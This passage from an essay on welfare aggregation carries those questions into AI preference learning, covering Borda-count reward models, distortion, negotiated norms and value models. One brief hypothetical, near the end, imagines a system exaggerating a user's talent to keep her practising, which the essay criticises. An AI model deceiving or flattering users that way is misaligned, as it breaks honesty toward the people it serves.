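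On her view, the welfare columns in the table above don't give the one true measure of welfare, and the argument about them is mostly about words. This seems plausible for 0.36 and 0.49, which nobody could have measured. Anyone who still prefers P has to give the mother more weight or say which of Harsanyi's conditions is false.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on vagueness. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up independent measures of welfare. They assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, her welfare measures must then also be utilities of Harsanyi's kind, and any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted sum of the same measures.

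The proof depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries, which rules out the case that made Sen doubtful, the cautious parents whose welfare and utility differ. So the proof is more useful to a utilitarian who already accepts Harsanyi's conditions than to a sceptic. It also doesn't determine the weights. John Broome and Mathias Risse proposed a further reply based on the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that this reply identifies something he and Sen had overlooked, but isn't persuaded that it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

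### Which desires should count

So far, every desire has counted. Suppose Ana's partner has an ex who wants Ana to stay, by 4 units, only because it would make her partner miserable. With the parents' 2, staying now totals 6, more than the partner's 5.

Harsanyi excluded such desires. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argued that a moral theory based on goodwill towards everyone shouldn't help people to act on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The ex's other desires would still count. This gives the right answer, but it means that someone has to judge desires by a moral standard before adding them up. It may also be hard to apply, because we may not know whether a neighbour who objects to Ana's practising is envious or just wants to sleep.

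Ng would exclude more desires. He argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, except insofar as it affects their own welfare. Suppose Ana's mother wants her to stay only because she thinks it would be best for Ana. If we count both Ana's welfare and her mother's wish, we count Ana twice, and someone with many devoted relatives would count for more than an orphan. Ng's rule avoids this, but it also excludes some of the desires people care about most.

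Another problem is that some people's desires cost more to satisfy than others'. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin imagines Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. Say that he and a friend split £100 equally, and at first each gets one unit of welfare per pound. Louis then learns to love fine wine and loses interest in everything cheaper, so he now gets only a quarter of a unit per pound. To make them equally well off, we would have to give Louis £80 and his friend £20, which leaves both with 20 units. His friend would lose 30 units because of Louis's choice. Dworkin concluded that we should share resources fairly instead of trying to equalise welfare.

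This is an objection to equalising welfare. Maximising total welfare has the opposite fault, because a planner would give all £100 to the friend, who would gain more from it. Louis may deserve that, but it would be much harsher if his parents had given him the taste when he was six. G. A. Cohen thought people deserve compensation for expensive tastes that they couldn't have helped acquiring. Dworkin disagreed, because people usually identify with their tastes and don't regard them as bad luck. Ana would probably agree with Dworkin about her need for a good piano, since she wouldn't want to lose her love of music.

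Adding up desires also goes wrong when people have learned to want too little, as Nussbaum's village women had with clean water. Suppose a government can pay for either a well in their village or a swimming pool in a rich town. If each woman's desire for the well has a strength of 1, and the same number of townspeople each want the pool with a strength of 5, the total favours the pool, so the women's poverty has weakened their claim to help. But if officials raise the women's score from 1 to 10, they are telling adults what they really want.

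Paternalism seems a bigger danger when a decision takes away something people value than when it gives them another option. Building a well doesn't force anyone to use it, and the women can say what they think of it after a year. If the officials banned a traditional festival to save money for the women's own good, they would be removing something the women value based on a guess. So it makes sense to ask for much better evidence before overriding a weak or adapted preference than before adding to someone's options.

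### One reward model for everybody

Developers of language models combine people's desires whenever they train a single reward model on comparisons from many people. They rarely choose a voting rule for this, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual training method uses one called the Borda count.

A reward model predicts people's choices from the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose the data cover every pair equally. Training adjusts the scores until the model's predicted wins for each answer add up to the answer's actual wins:

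Σ predicted share choosing A over *x* = Σ actual share choosing A over *x*

where *x* stands for each of the other answers in turn. If the two sides differed, a small change in A's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted record, so it must also have a better actual record. Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, assume users always choose the answer they prefer.

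| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most users prefer A to B, but the reward model scores B highest. With A's score set to 0, B gets about 0.31 and C gets −1.24. B wins because it always beats C, an option no sensible system would show anyone. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won.

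The majority could also get A by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who provide feedback therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want.

The method can fail minorities too. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. The students give feedback on whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help Americans from low-income families pay for college. If 80% of the students are well off and prefer to hear about something else by 1 unit, while 20% are poor and prefer to hear about the grants by 10 units, then mentioning the grants is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the chatbot learns to leave them out, because each student's feedback counts as one vote and the vote is four to one against mentioning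 them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under some mild conditions, scores do rank answers by average utility if people's disagreements have the same random pattern for every answer. That pattern is unlikely for Pell Grants, which matter enormously to some users and hardly at all to others. They also prove that when people always choose what they prefer, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Giving less weight to extreme desires isn't always bad, since a small group might have an extreme desire to hurt someone.

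As a partial remedy, they train a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on data in which some comparisons rewarded helpful answers and others harmless ones. When given prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. The new model did so 13.4% of the time when it judged each answer by the low end of its range, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Judging by the low end is cautious, but it gives a lot of weight to a few people who strongly dislike an answer.

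### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly such methods can do. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any system could have given people to the average utility the method gives them. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

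They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the usual noisy rule, in which *b* measures consistency. If each user makes just one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(*b* / 2) × (1 + e^(−*b*)) / (1 − e^(−*b*))

on some population of users.

| *b* | How often people pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion | Share of possible welfare |
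|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, because mistakes show how strong a preference is. Someone who barely prefers A will often pick B. If people never make mistakes, a preference of 1 unit looks the same as a preference of 5, as in a majority vote. If developers could ask the same person each question many times, they could estimate her utilities from her mistakes and avoid the loss.

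When *b* is large, the standard method's distortion is at least about *b*, roughly twice this minimum. In practice, developers also restrict how far the trained model can move from the original. With that restriction, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with *b*, or have no limit if the two answers in each comparison aren't sampled independently.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat on average in direct comparisons. With the three answers above, it would always choose A, which beats both others. But if everyone always chose what they preferred, this method wouldn't help the poorer students, because most users would still vote against hearing about the grants.

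These are worst cases, so ordinary users may lose much less. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally consistent and that their utilities are measured in a common unit, which gamble-based utilities don't provide.

One way to lose less is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) notes that chatbots often have information about their users. Suppose half of users want a short answer and half want a long one, and each gets a utility of 1 from the right length and 0 from the wrong one. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average of 0.5, but a system that can tell them apart can give everyone 1.

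This is harder when groups overlap. A user might be a student, a parent and a nurse, but the system can show her only one answer. The method learns from one comparison per user and, given enough data, achieves the same minimum distortion within every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but smaller groups require more data. If members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

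Brodkey and colleagues tested this method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, a clear improvement on the 1.28 from ordinary Nash learning. But coffee is an easy case because two people can drink different coffees, while Ana can't be both the person her parents want and the person her partner wants. Someone also has to choose the groups, and if the company never thinks of low-income students as a group, the method gives them no guarantee.

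### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should make each AI system follow norms suited to its role, instead of aiming to satisfy combined preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree to these norms. An AI careers adviser, for example, might have to give accurate information and leave the decision to the client. Ana's mother and partner disagree about what she should do, but both could probably accept that adviser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers often ask people whether an answer meets one specific standard, such as harmlessness, and then treat the replies as showing what people want all things considered.

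The proposal works best when people who disagree about outcomes can still agree on rules. When they can't, someone has to decide who has a stake and what happens if negotiations fail. For example, a tobacco company has a stake in how chatbots discuss smoking, and it can afford better negotiators than most smokers can.

A defender of preferences could add that agreeing to a norm itself expresses a preference. If 70% of people want the adviser to volunteer an opinion and 30% don't, we again have to count people or weigh the strength of their preferences. Contractualists, who judge rules by whether everyone affected could reasonably accept them, avoid this by comparing how serious each person's complaint is instead of adding the complaints together. A mild annoyance to millions then can't outweigh serious harm to one person. This would help the students who need Pell Grants, but someone still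 has to judge which complaint is more serious, which is another comparison between people.

### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should represent why people want things, because a preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or under pressure from relatives. It proposes "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from addictions and fads. They would also record how values support one another, as when someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. These models are meant to guide institutions as well as AI systems, since a company can turn a user's wish for friendship into a target for daily visits.

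They criticise attempts to correct people's preferences, because a researcher can't determine from preferences alone what counts as addiction or enough information. They add that even choosing which questions to ask someone requires some idea of what people value, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons.

But their own approach also needs someone to separate values from everything else. They suggest relying on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, and they compare the model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. Most people would recognise love and honesty as values, but they might disagree about family honour, or about whether Ana's wish to escape her parents' expectations is a value or just a mood. If designers settle such disagreements by asking most people, they are relying on majority opinion again.

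A defender of preferences could also say that knowing people's reasons doesn't remove the need for weights. Suppose one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because speech can threaten safety. Knowing these reasons gives the groups something to discuss, but if they still disagree, a moderator has to choose. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples, so it is hard to tell how often better descriptions would resolve such conflicts.

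### Following aspirations

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make the more drastic proposal that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their actual preferences, which can keep societies corrupt, ill-informed or cruel. In their view, every system should aim to be competent, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem rather than merely pleasing her. It must also be accurate, honest and lawful. Systems that meet these requirements could adapt to people's legitimate disagreements, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

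One objection to negotiated norms is that people who hold harmful values could negotiate those values into the result. Surveys suggest that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Some of the other evidence offered for this objection is weaker. Around nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through personal connections is common, but people can say a practice is common and still wish it would end.

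Kazeev and Phan's treatment of honesty has an advantage over simply maximising good outcomes. A system designed only to maximise them might exaggerate Ana's talent to keep her practising. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this however well it worked, because they treat honesty as a limit on how a system may pursue its aim.

Kazeev and Phan say nobody has to vote on what the floor includes, because we can check each part of it against something other than opinion. Facts determine whether a claim is accurate, and results show whether advice was competent. That's true, but facts don't determine that accuracy should take priority over, say, comforting a dying patient. They accept that relying on such checks is a choice rooted in a particular tradition, but reply that AI developers have largely made this choice already, and that a published floor is easier to challenge than the preferences of whichever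 raters a company happened to hire. This is a fair criticism of current practice, although a company could also publish who its raters were and survey a more representative group.

Someone who favours preferences might accept the whole floor but justify it differently. Kazeev and Phan say the floor expresses what people want from AI when they reflect, and that people's stated preferences already favour accuracy and honesty over flattery. If so, the floor rests on considered preferences, and Kazeev and Phan's real objection is to learning from quick ratings. They would reply that the floor shouldn't depend on continued support, because majorities can be wrong even after reflection. This reply is hardest to accept for lawfulness, since people who live under a bad law may have good reasons to want an assistant that helps them avoid it.

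The floor also leaves many decisions open. An honest, competent and lawful chatbot could still be blunt or gentle with someone who asks whether to give up her career. When the company can't tell which a user would want, it needs a default, and the floor doesn't settle whether that should be the one most users slightly prefer or the one a few users badly need.
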